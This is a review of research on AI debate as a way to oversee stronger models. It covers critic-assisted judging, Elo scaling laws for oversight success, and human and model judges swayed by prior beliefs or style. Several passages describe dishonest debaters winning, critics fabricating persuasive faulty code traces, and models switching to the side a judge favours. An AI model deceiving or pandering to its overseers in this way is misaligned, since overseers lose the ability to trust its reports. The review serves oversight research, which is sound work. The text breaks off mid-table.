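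A model checked solutions better than it wrote them in all five pairings, but debate still failed in two, so this advantage is not enough. The pairings where debate worked differed from those where it failed in how the critic compared with the judge. The critics' scores in this table were calculated from the published counts of their right and wrong assessments. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the code or deriving the rule of a puzzle.

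| Judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1 with the solution only | Judge's macro-F1 in debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 67%, 53% |

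A programming problem about trees shows how a critic can help. The program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. It rejected only totals smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no problem and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge derived it again and tried three nodes with a requested total of 3. The program built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected the program.

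A gpt-oss judge missed a similar opportunity. The critic correctly pointed out that the program failed when n was 0, where the right answer is 1. In a table, the judge claimed that the code had a special rule for this case and printed 1, but the code had no such rule and printed 4. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than these cases suggest. Claude Opus alone labeled whether each judge had checked anything, and no person tested its labels. The two conditions either both held or both failed in every pairing, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The first condition alone could explain the two failures, because a critic that classifies no better than the judge has nothing to add, even if the judge checks everything it says.

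In their later account, Elasky and colleagues are more doubtful that the successful judges were really checking. The larger Qwen judge judged 87.5% of cases correctly when the critic was right, but only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop is expected, because problems that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too. But the researchers conclude that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic being a better classifier than the judge, and the judge approving the critic's conclusions.

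On this view, the gain from debate should shrink when the judge improves, and it did. When Qwen3.5-122B was the judge as well as the proposer and critic, debate's advantage over consultancy on programming problems fell to 3.3 points, because the judge was better at assessing solutions alone.

### One criticism does the work

The speeches after the critic's opening assessment made no measurable difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and that assessment gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* estimates that a full debate between Gemini models cost $0.49 per puzzle and the short version $0.13, not counting the original solution.

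Adding a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution, without a critic, didn't help either. In a preliminary test on programming problems, the larger Qwen judge's score did not change significantly, and the smaller one's fell by 5.6 points. So the benefit of a critic does not come merely from using more computation.

Together with the results on hidden stories, this means the exchange of replies seems unnecessary in every experiment so far with language-model debaters. But the models had no training in debate and may not know how to use a reply. The researchers also warn that later speeches could still matter in training, which they did not test.

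### Mathematics again, and a harder baseline

Elasky and colleagues later added difficult mathematics problems, for a total of eight pairings, and counted five in which debate helped compared with consultancy. A judge who sees only the proposed solution, with no speeches, is a harder baseline and the closest equivalent to direct answering in this format.

| Judge on mathematics problems | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
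|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

In all three cases, hearing the proposer defend its solution made the judge worse. For gpt-oss, debate only undid that damage, and for the smallest judge it did not fully undo it. Only the larger Qwen judge did better with a debate than with the solution alone, by about five points. Code and puzzles showed much larger gains over this baseline, with the three successful pairings scoring 15 to 19 points higher in debate. Consultancy is therefore not a neutral baseline even when the consultant chooses its answer, since a sincere but mistaken defence can also mislead a judge.

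One reader objected that macro-F1 might artificially favour debate, because judges score higher on it when they divide their verdicts more evenly, and a lone consultant makes judges agree more. Elasky and colleagues calculated that random judges with the same rates of agreement would differ by about one point on programming problems, far less than the 14 they had found. Plain accuracy also rose in the five successful pairings, by 10.8 and 10.9 points on the puzzles and 7.6 on code, but by only 5.0 (gpt-oss) and 2.5 (Qwen) in mathematics.

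These comparisons also need a reliable answer key, and debate is unusually sensitive to a bad one. In the team's earlier experiments on another programming collection, BigCodeBench, judges accepted 90% of the programs marked wrong after a debate, but only 30% when they saw the solution alone. The researchers traced this to faults in the collection. In one task, the instructions called for a series of dates including both the first and last day, but the test was written for a series one entry shorter. Both debaters followed the instructions and the judge approved their programs, which then failed the test. An automated review of the 1,140 tasks flagged problems in 57%. The team abandoned several other collections because the labels were unreliable or the models already solved nearly everything.

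### Mistakes instead of lies

Five pairings, or eight if mathematics is included, are too few to show that the two conditions hold generally, and the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis. Each judge also came from the same model family as its critic, or a closely related one, so the two may share blind spots that a judge from an unrelated family would not have.

Nobody in these experiments had to defend a wrong answer, which is a more basic limit. A proposer with a wrong solution had usually made an honest mistake, and the critic could point it out or agree with the solution. The reader who questioned macro-F1 also said that this is closer to grading with extra steps than to debate, and that scalable oversight has to be tested against an opponent who is trying to win. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format is not adversarial and plan to train models in both adversarial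 and non-adversarial formats.

Their critics erred mostly by missing flaws. They objected to a correct solution in fewer than 2% of cases on the puzzles and in 3% to 11% on code, where some of the objections were persuasive fabrications. One critic traced a correct program but skipped a step that updated a counter, concluded that the program failed, and repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. A critic assigned to attack every solution would have a reason to produce such traces routinely. The larger Qwen judge classified fewer than half of the cases correctly when its critic was wrong, so its good results depended on a critic that was usually right and had no reason to deceive it.

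## Differences in ability between judge and debaters, and between the debaters

In the experiments with a critic, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The pairings of critic and judge also differed in task and model family, so they provide little evidence about how large a gap in ability debate can overcome. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried many more combinations of judge and debaters in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* and fitted curves to the results.

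### Rating judges against debaters

Engels and colleagues treated debate as a contest between the judge, who wins by choosing the correct answer, and the debaters, who win if the judge chooses the wrong one. Thirteen models played both roles, in every combination. The format followed Kenton and colleagues. The debaters spoke in turn for three rounds, and the judge could not read any article that a question was about. The researchers took 20 questions from each of four collections, which covered common misconceptions, formal logic, Wikipedia articles and the QuALITY stories.

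Each model has one Elo rating as a judge, J, and another as a debater, D. The ratings predict the result of a debate:

judge's chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

A judge with the same rating as the debaters succeeds half the time. A judge rated 100 points higher succeeds 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower succeeds 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They expected a curve with three parts. Below some level of ability, a model plays so badly that small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its rating in the game rises in a straight line as its general ability increases. The line goes flat again once the model plays perfectly and cannot improve. They included the flat parts only where the data justified the extra complexity.

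Engels and colleagues found that judges' ratings rose with general ability for the questions about misconceptions, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. The pattern was similar for the stories and logic problems, but both ratings were mostly flat for the Wikipedia questions. Flat ratings for debaters mean that stronger debaters made judges neither more nor less accurate. By contrast, Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, and Kenton and colleagues reported some evidence of this. Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions per collection, so they could easily have missed a modest trend.

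The rising line for judges is also ambiguous, because the ratings depend only on final verdicts. A more capable judge may get more out of a debate, or may already know more of the answers. The story result is better evidence that more capable judges are better at judging debates, because no judge could read the stories.

### From a 400-point gap to a success rate

For debate, Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7% when the supervised system is 400 points above the first judge in general ability. The estimate allows for supervision in stages, where a trusted model judges a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted judge of an even stronger one. Every stage must succeed, so the overall rate is the product of the stages' rates. The researchers calculated the overall rate for one to 20 stages and used the highest.

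A 400-point gap in general ability is not the same as a 400-point gap in debate ratings, which would give a success rate of only 9%. Suppose that a judge as able as the debaters has a debate rating 112 points above theirs. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds a quarter of a point to a judge's debate rating and nothing to a debater's. A judge who is 400 points less able then loses 100 of the 112 points, and in a single stage

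success rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−12/400)) = 51.7%.

The starting lead and the slope are invented for illustration, but a 51.7% success rate does imply a remaining lead of 12 points if one stage covers the whole gap. With two equally difficult stages, each would have to succeed 72% of the time to reach 51.7% overall. If the debaters' line is flat, extra stages cannot help, because the first judge would find weak debaters as hard to judge as strong ones and each later stage would only add another chance to fail.

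A judge who flips a coin succeeds 50% of the time, so debate provides almost no supervision at this gap. The estimates for the study's three other games were between 9% and 14%, but they are not comparable to the debate figure because random players almost never win those games.

The general ratings of the models in the experiment ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points. No two models were 400 points apart, so the estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue straight beyond the data. It also assumes that the stages succeed or fail independently, and that a model which passes one stage can be trusted to judge the next. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena and reflect what users like as well as what models can do.

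### The same advisers with different judges

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same two advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with different judges. They gave both advisers hard multiple-choice questions and kept those that exactly one of them answered correctly. In the debates, each adviser defended its own answer for five rounds and could not change it.

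They compared this with a cooperative protocol they call disagreement resolution. On each turn, a model reads the other's reasoning, lists the points where they conflict, and decides which model has the better argument on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when the models agree or after five turns, and the judge gives a verdict.

The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines), and Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard test across more than 100 subjects).

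| Questions | Judge | Judge alone | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-4o-mini | 24.6% | 63.9% | 67.5% |
| GPQA | Gemma 3 4B | 26.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| SuperGPQA | GPT-4o-mini | 18.3% | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| SuperGPQA | Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 52.0% | 64.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-4o-mini | 11.4% | 34.7% | 38.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemma 3 4B | 20.5% | 44.3% | 37.5% |

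Debate looks more helpful here than it was because a judge alone had to choose among all the options, while the debaters narrowed the choice to two, one of which was correct. Random guessing between those two would give 50% accuracy, and Gemma scored about 50% or lower.

One published debate shows how a weak judge can still benefit from debate. The task was to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and to identify the correct intermediate result. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, got it wrong alone. In the debate, Claude gave the solution (3 + 3/7) × 7 and pointed out that GPT-4o's alternative, 3 × 7 + 3, used only three of the numbers. The judge could check both claims even though it couldn't find the solution itself, and it chose correctly.

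To study the effect of the judge's ability, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three on each set of questions by their accuracy alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges.

These averages are weak evidence because each combines only three results and the researchers report no significance test for them. In the table, disagreement resolution differs significantly from debate only for Gemma on GPQA and SuperGPQA. The ranking can also depend on a small difference in scores. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini ranks below Gemma because it answered 31 of the 126 questions correctly and Gemma answered 33, yet disagreement resolution had a much larger advantage with Gemma.

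The comparison by judge ability used only one pair of advisers. The study also tested GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, but left that pair out of the ranking because the judges' abilities hardly varied on its questions. With that pair, disagreement resolution beat debate by 21.3 points on average, and the difference was significant in all six comparisons.

The pattern across judges probably reflects changes in debate rather than in disagreement resolution. Once the advisers agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the judge's ability could have little effect on the result. In the table, the two judges' accuracy differs by less than two points under disagreement resolution and by 10 to 16 points under debate.

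Across both pairs of advisers, accuracy averaged 62.1% with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. Always believing the more accurate adviser would have given 64.6%. When the judge saw separate arguments from the two advisers, accuracy was 57.0%, so the debaters' replies may have made the judges less accurate. The researchers assume that advisers try to find the truth, and consider both protocols vulnerable if they do not. But two dishonest advisers could agree on a wrong answer under disagreement resolution, whereas debate requires one side to keep objecting.

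Replies may help a weak judge more when the debaters have been trained. In an experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model answered, a second responded, and the first could then reply. (RLAIF is like RLHF, but with AI models providing the ratings.) With the reply, a deliberately weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was without it. The researchers see this as tentative evidence for longer exchanges.

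### When one debater is stronger

The 2018 proposal calls for debaters of roughly equal strength, and most experiments do this by using two copies of one model. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* instead matched different models against each other on 145 questions without correct answers, mostly moral dilemmas. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When both debaters wrote at the same time and each argued both positions, o3 won 80% of its debates against Gemini, and their Elo ratings were 199 points apart.

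A difference that large could cancel out the advantage of being right. In Khan and colleagues' experiment with hidden stories, defending the correct answer was worth about 200 points. If A is that advantage and S is the dishonest debater's lead in skill, then

honest debater's win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − A)/400)).

With A = 200 and S = 199, the honest debater wins only half of the debates. The two numbers come from different tasks and judges, so the calculation gives only a rough sense of scale.

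Speaking order can also give one side an advantage. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker can answer each speech immediately and has the last word. Simultaneous speeches remove this advantage. In another experiment, however, the human judges of debates about detective stories favoured whoever spoke first.

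If each side speaks first equally often, speaking order favours neither the honest nor the dishonest side overall, but the order effect can still reduce accuracy. If speaking second were worth 300 Elo points and being right were worth 200, the honest debater would win 95% of debates when speaking second and 36% when speaking first. The average is 65%, compared with 76% without the order effect.

### Arguing for a position the model holds

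*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* mainly tested whether models argue better for what they believe. The researchers asked each model 300 questions, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each question five times and treated the model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped those that any model answered inconsistently, which left the 145 used in the debates.

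All four models had higher ratings and were more persuasive in consultancy when they defended positions they believed.

But the judge's own opinions may explain much of this. On a given question, the judge chose the same position in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, regardless of which models were debating. If the judge shared many of the debaters' moral views, a model defending its own belief was often defending the judge's belief too. A better test would have two models that disagree about a question each defend the same position against the same opponent.

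Shared opinions would also help explain why models won more often when arguing for their own beliefs, even though GPT-5 rated their arguments against those beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments that one model had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against it, without indicating which was which. They suggest that people put more effort into defending something they don't believe, and that models may do something similar. If the arguments against the models' beliefs really were better, argument quality does not explain why models won more often with their own beliefs.

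When the researchers let models choose a position and described a judge who leaned against their beliefs, the models often switched to the judge's side. They rarely switched without such a description. This is a risk for open debate, where a debater who knows the judge's opinions might choose the answer the judge wants to hear.

### Why truth needs an advantage

Debate can work only if being right helps a debater win. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) models a judge who follows the rules of probability. For such a judge,

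log-odds of answer 1 after the debate = log-odds before + log [P(arguments if answer 1 is correct) / P(arguments if answer 2 is correct)].

If the debaters would make the same arguments whichever answer was correct, the two probabilities are equal, so the last term is zero and the judge learns nothing. The paper's condition is that, when the debaters disagree, both can justify their answers well enough and both are more persuasive when defending the correct answer.

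A debater's belief gives the truth an advantage only if the belief is true. Suppose the debater whose answer matches what both models believe wins 70% of debates. If the models are right about 80% of the questions, the honest debater wins

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%.

If the models are right about only 40% of the questions, the honest debater wins 46% of the time. Debate would then reveal what the models believe, which is useful if a model is hiding what it knows but does not correct a mistake both debaters share.

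*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* presents its findings as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But its questions have no correct answers, so the findings cannot show that judges favor true answers. At most, they show that models are more persuasive when they are sincere. Even that could be a result of honesty training, and the researchers note that lying gets easier for people with practice. A model with practice at deception might argue equally well for either side.

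### Does debate work best at an intermediate gap?

Several results suggest that debate helps most when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. On text problems that the judge could see in full, Kenton and colleagues found that debate improved on direct answering for only one judge, which was neither the weakest nor the strongest they tested. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic helped a somewhat weaker judge much more than a judge as strong as itself, and did not help the smallest judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found no significant gain for any of the three small open models it tested.

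Some of this pattern follows from simple arithmetic. If a judge cannot follow the arguments at all, debate changes its right answers as readily as its wrong ones, so debate does not improve its accuracy and may reduce it. A judge as able as the debaters can usually find the flaws alone. So if debate helps at all, it must help most when the judge's ability is between these extremes. This does not apply when the text is hidden from the judge, because even a very able judge then has to guess without the debaters.

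The more important question is whether the peak depends on the judge's own ability or on the gap between judge and debaters. If a judge only needs to be able to follow an argument, people could keep supervising debaters as they become much stronger. If the gap matters, people will eventually be too weak to judge. The flat line for debaters in Engels and colleagues' experiment supports the first possibility, but it covers only 274 points and a few questions. Experiments that change only the judge cannot settle this, because changing the judge's ability also changes the gap.

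### A test that varied only the gap

The gap in ability between judge and debaters can't change unless the judge or the debaters change, so a good test would pair each of several judges with debaters of several abilities. Suppose six versions of one model have abilities from 1 to 6. The gap is the same for a judge at level 1 with debaters at level 3 as for a judge at level 3 with debaters at level 5. If only the gap matters, debate should help both judges equally. If only the judge's ability matters, each judge's gain from debate should stay about the same as the debaters get stronger.

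The judges should all come from the same model family and be trained to judge in the same way, so that differences in style aren't mistaken for differences in ability. They should all read the same stored debates, with equal word limits and simultaneous speeches. Each question should have two possible answers and be shown in full, but be too hard for any judge working alone to do better than guessing. Every judge would then start at about 50% accuracy, with equal room to improve. A separate set of debates could keep the judge and one debater the same and vary only the opponent's strength, with each debater defending the correct answer half the time.

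If accuracy is around 70%, the experiment would need roughly 1,300 questions for each combination to reliably detect a five-point difference between two of them. Fewer would be enough if both combinations used the same questions. Engels and colleagues used 20 questions per collection.

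## Human judges with wrong beliefs, and judges swayed by style

In most experiments so far, judges started without an opinion because they had not read the story or could not solve the problem. People who supervise AI systems will often have an opinion before a debate begins, and it may be wrong. They may also respond to a debater's style and not just to the evidence.

Judges' prior knowledge can distort an experiment. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied simple forms of oversight in which people knew that a model was right most of the time but not always. They also reanalysed earlier, more optimistic results and concluded that evaluators in those studies had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve. They recommend checking whether a protocol is robust to evaluators' biases and whether it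 beats deferring to the model.

### COVID-19 claims and prior beliefs

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 650 US residents about the origin of COVID-19, the safety and effectiveness of vaccines, and whether masks protect people. They selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

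These judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who trusts masks in general could still get this wrong. Judges first marked the claim true or false and said how confident they were. After three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, in which they could ask questions, they answered again. The model could cite web pages from a supplied collection that included real misinformation, and judges could not read the pages.

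| Judges | Debate: accuracy before, after | Consultancy: accuracy before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues report improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, but these figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. About half of the 15.2-point difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. The 4.7-point difference for sceptics is not statistically significant.

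Consultancy harmed mainstream judges more because they were easier to talk out of a right answer. When the consultant argued against a correct first answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5% of the time and sceptics kept it 60.9% of the time. Across both groups, judges ended with the wrong answer in 63% of sessions with a dishonest consultant, but in 30% of debates.

Debate was better at protecting right answers than at correcting firmly held wrong ones. Among judges who began with a right answer and at least 70% confidence, 13.1% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 26.7% after a consultancy. Debate corrected 61.5% of wrong answers held with less than 40% confidence, but only 33.3% of those held with at least 70%. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the high-confidence wrong answers, although this difference could be due to chance.

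Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

The experiment is weaker evidence about false beliefs than its design suggests. Sceptics were only two to four points less accurate than mainstream judges at the start, so their general views evidently had little effect on their judgement of most of the specific claims. The comparison between consultancy and debate is also somewhat biased towards debate. Consultancy came first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their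 reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practised. This matters less for the seven-point gains within debate sessions, though careful people may also learn more from a debate.

### Model judges with human personas

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the claims while role-playing as the human participants. Each persona included a participant's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19.

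| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| Human participants | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Surprisingly, personas helped even though half of them came with false beliefs. The researchers suggest that judges like these could supervise advanced models, but the personas did not make GPT-4o's verdicts more like those of the people it was imitating. It agreed with them on 66.1% of debates with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges who were right 70% and 78% of the time, and who made their mistakes independently, would already agree on about 61%. The persona results are therefore weak evidence about how real sceptics respond to debate. They do suggest that knowing the judge's background gave the dishonest debater no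 special advantage, at least when the debater had not been trained to use it.

### False beliefs about new technologies

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 questions on which a false general belief leads to specific errors. The questions cover ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had recommended measuring judges' beliefs in advance and testing whether debate reduces the influence of those beliefs.

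Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States constrained an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. People who think supersonic aircraft never worked will tend to choose the false statement.

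Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements for three rounds, writing at most 100 words per turn. Participants read the debate and answered again. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't affect their verdict. A second group read a debate and answered a related question, such as one about an aircraft accident in 2000. A third group questioned a consultant, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

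| Protocol | People | Right general belief: before, after | Wrong general belief: before, after | Everyone: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 61.7%, 70.2% | 20.0%, 44.4% | 41.3%, 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 73.2%, 70.7% | 31.3%, 47.9% | 50.6%, 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 60.4%, 58.3% | 37.5%, 34.4% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

After debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Having an opponent clearly helped, but the dishonest debater still won 42% of debates. Among people who started with the wrong general belief, it won 56%, so their accuracy was still below 50% even though it had more than doubled.

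The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. The first group happened to start at 41%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. If some of them were guessing both times, their accuracy would tend to rise towards 50% whatever the debaters wrote.

A better estimate includes two more groups, who also judged a debate on the question they had answered before they discussed it with others. Accuracy across the three groups, 324 people in all, rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of these people, 58 switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, an imbalance that would be very unlikely by chance. The benefit is therefore more certain than the first group's p-value of 0.028 implies, but closer to ten percentage points than 16. Accuracy among people with the wrong general belief rose from 28% to 44%.

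The results for related questions are inconclusive. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because final accuracy was almost the same as in the first group. But the margin of error on that comparison is about 14 points, and 58.4% is not significantly better than guessing.

### Why the dishonest side won so often

The judges in this experiment had no verified quotations to rely on, unlike the people in Khan and colleagues' experiment, who reached 88% accuracy. In one published debate, the honest debater pointed out that the supersonic airliner Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. In the same round, before either side had seen the other's argument, the dishonest debater wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had never heard of Concorde had to choose between two confident claims.

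Carro and colleagues required each debater's arguments to fit the general statement on its side, which probably made the lies easier to refute. The dishonest debater had to argue as if reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed. Without the rule, a more skilful liar could have admitted that Concorde flew and lied only about American policy. The researchers introduced the rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up arguing for the same position in different words.

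The questions may also contain errors, because the researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have experts check them. One general statement they treated as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

Judges here would also have been far more accurate if they had copied a commercial model's answers instead of judging a debate. Five such models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered 84% to 93% of the same questions correctly without any debate. But copying a model's answers is sensible only if people have good reason to trust the model, and debate is intended for cases where they do not.

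Judges' confidence was more useful after debate than after consultancy. Average confidence rose from 58 to 68 out of 100 with debate, and from 57 to 73 with consultancy, even though consultancy did not improve accuracy. Among debate judgements made with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy was 74%. A supervisor could therefore discard uncertain verdicts, but many questions would then go unanswered.

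### Mixed results for model judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models. They let the models answer normally in one condition and instructed them to hold either the right or the wrong general belief in another.

| Judge | No assigned belief: before, after debate | Wrong belief assigned: before, after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9%, 90.4% | 16.7%, 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4%, 84.9% | 17.7%, 26.8% |
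| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9%, 96.0% | 6.1%, 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8%, 91.3% | 3.5%, 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3%, 79.0% | 13.1%, 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4%, 62.8% | 25.2%, 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2%, 58.6% | 44.7%, 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3%, 47.5% | 11.3%, 17.5% |

When judges had no assigned belief, only GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy with a single adviser, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate was no worse for it than consultancy.

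The researchers' main explanation is that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. These models' training data probably included many of the facts, so debate could add little. The researchers also suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too similar in ability to the debaters, while the small models may be too weak to assess the arguments. Like Kenton and colleagues, they add that models may be unused to judging debates.

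Part of the contrast between people and models comes from how accurate they were before the debate. Across the three groups of human judges, debate corrected 35% of wrong answers and overturned 16% of right ones. If judges who started at 85% accuracy changed their answers at the same rates, their accuracy would fall to about 77%, close to Claude Sonnet 4's result. At these rates, debate would raise accuracy only for judges who started below about 69%. GPT-5.2 improved from a high starting point because debate corrected more than 40% of its wrong answers and overturned only about 1% of its right ones.

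For the small models, most of the loss in accuracy came from the order of the arguments. Without an assigned belief, Gemma was 68% accurate when it read the argument for the true statement first and 27% when it read that argument second. For Llama, the figures were 83% and 42%. When the true argument came first, debate lowered Gemma's accuracy only slightly and raised Llama's. Order had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4 in the condition where the researchers compared it with the small models.

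The results with assigned beliefs are harder to interpret because the instructions told models to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to a false answer may have followed the first instruction more closely than the second. GPT-5.2's results depended heavily on the instruction. Reading the same debates raised its accuracy to 99.5% when it was assigned the right belief and lowered it to 5.6% when it was assigned the wrong one.

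### Voting and discussion

Groups of judges are one proposed defence against debaters who learn to exploit a single judge's predictable errors. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues tested voting by putting people who had judged the same debate into 72 groups of three. The judges had never met or seen each other's verdicts.

A simple majority vote was right for 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest figure for any of the human protocols. The weighting added only two correct groups out of 72, so its advantage over a simple vote could easily be luck.

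Voting amplifies judges' tendency to be right or wrong. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time, but if each is right 44% of the time, the majority is right only 41% of the time. In groups where most members began with the wrong general belief, even the weighted vote was right only 44.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% in groups where most began with the right belief. Larger juries would therefore not help on questions where most people end a debate with the wrong answer.

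Discussion did not help people either. After reading a debate, 127 people joined small chat groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When 105 other people each joined a discussion with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

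The researchers then tested panels of models with assigned beliefs. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels where two of the three copies had the right belief. The scoring somewhat exaggerates the harm, because the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong. Discussion without a forced consensus had little effect on panels of three copies. With seven copies, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, but the fall was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

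Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges that mixed different models. These models also had different demographic personas, so either kind of diversity could explain the gain. In panels of identical models, judges mostly moved towards the majority view, whether or not it was right. Copies of one model share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

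### Style in debates about detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues tested whether a debater's style can change the verdict. They used four detective stories with known culprits, and had one AI debater accuse the culprit while the other accused an innocent suspect. Each debater described the scene, made its case and gave a rebuttal, and neither could invent facts. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without seeing the original story, and earned a bonus for choosing the side that accused the culprit.

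In most of the debates, one side argued plainly while the other used one of four styles: verbosity, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which relies on people's attachment to the first information they hear. The honest side used the style in half of these debates and the dishonest side in the other half.

People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a style, and 49.7% of the time when the other speaker did. Liu and colleagues estimate the average effect of a style as half of this gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Using a style helped both honest and dishonest speakers.

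| Style | Shift towards the side using it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
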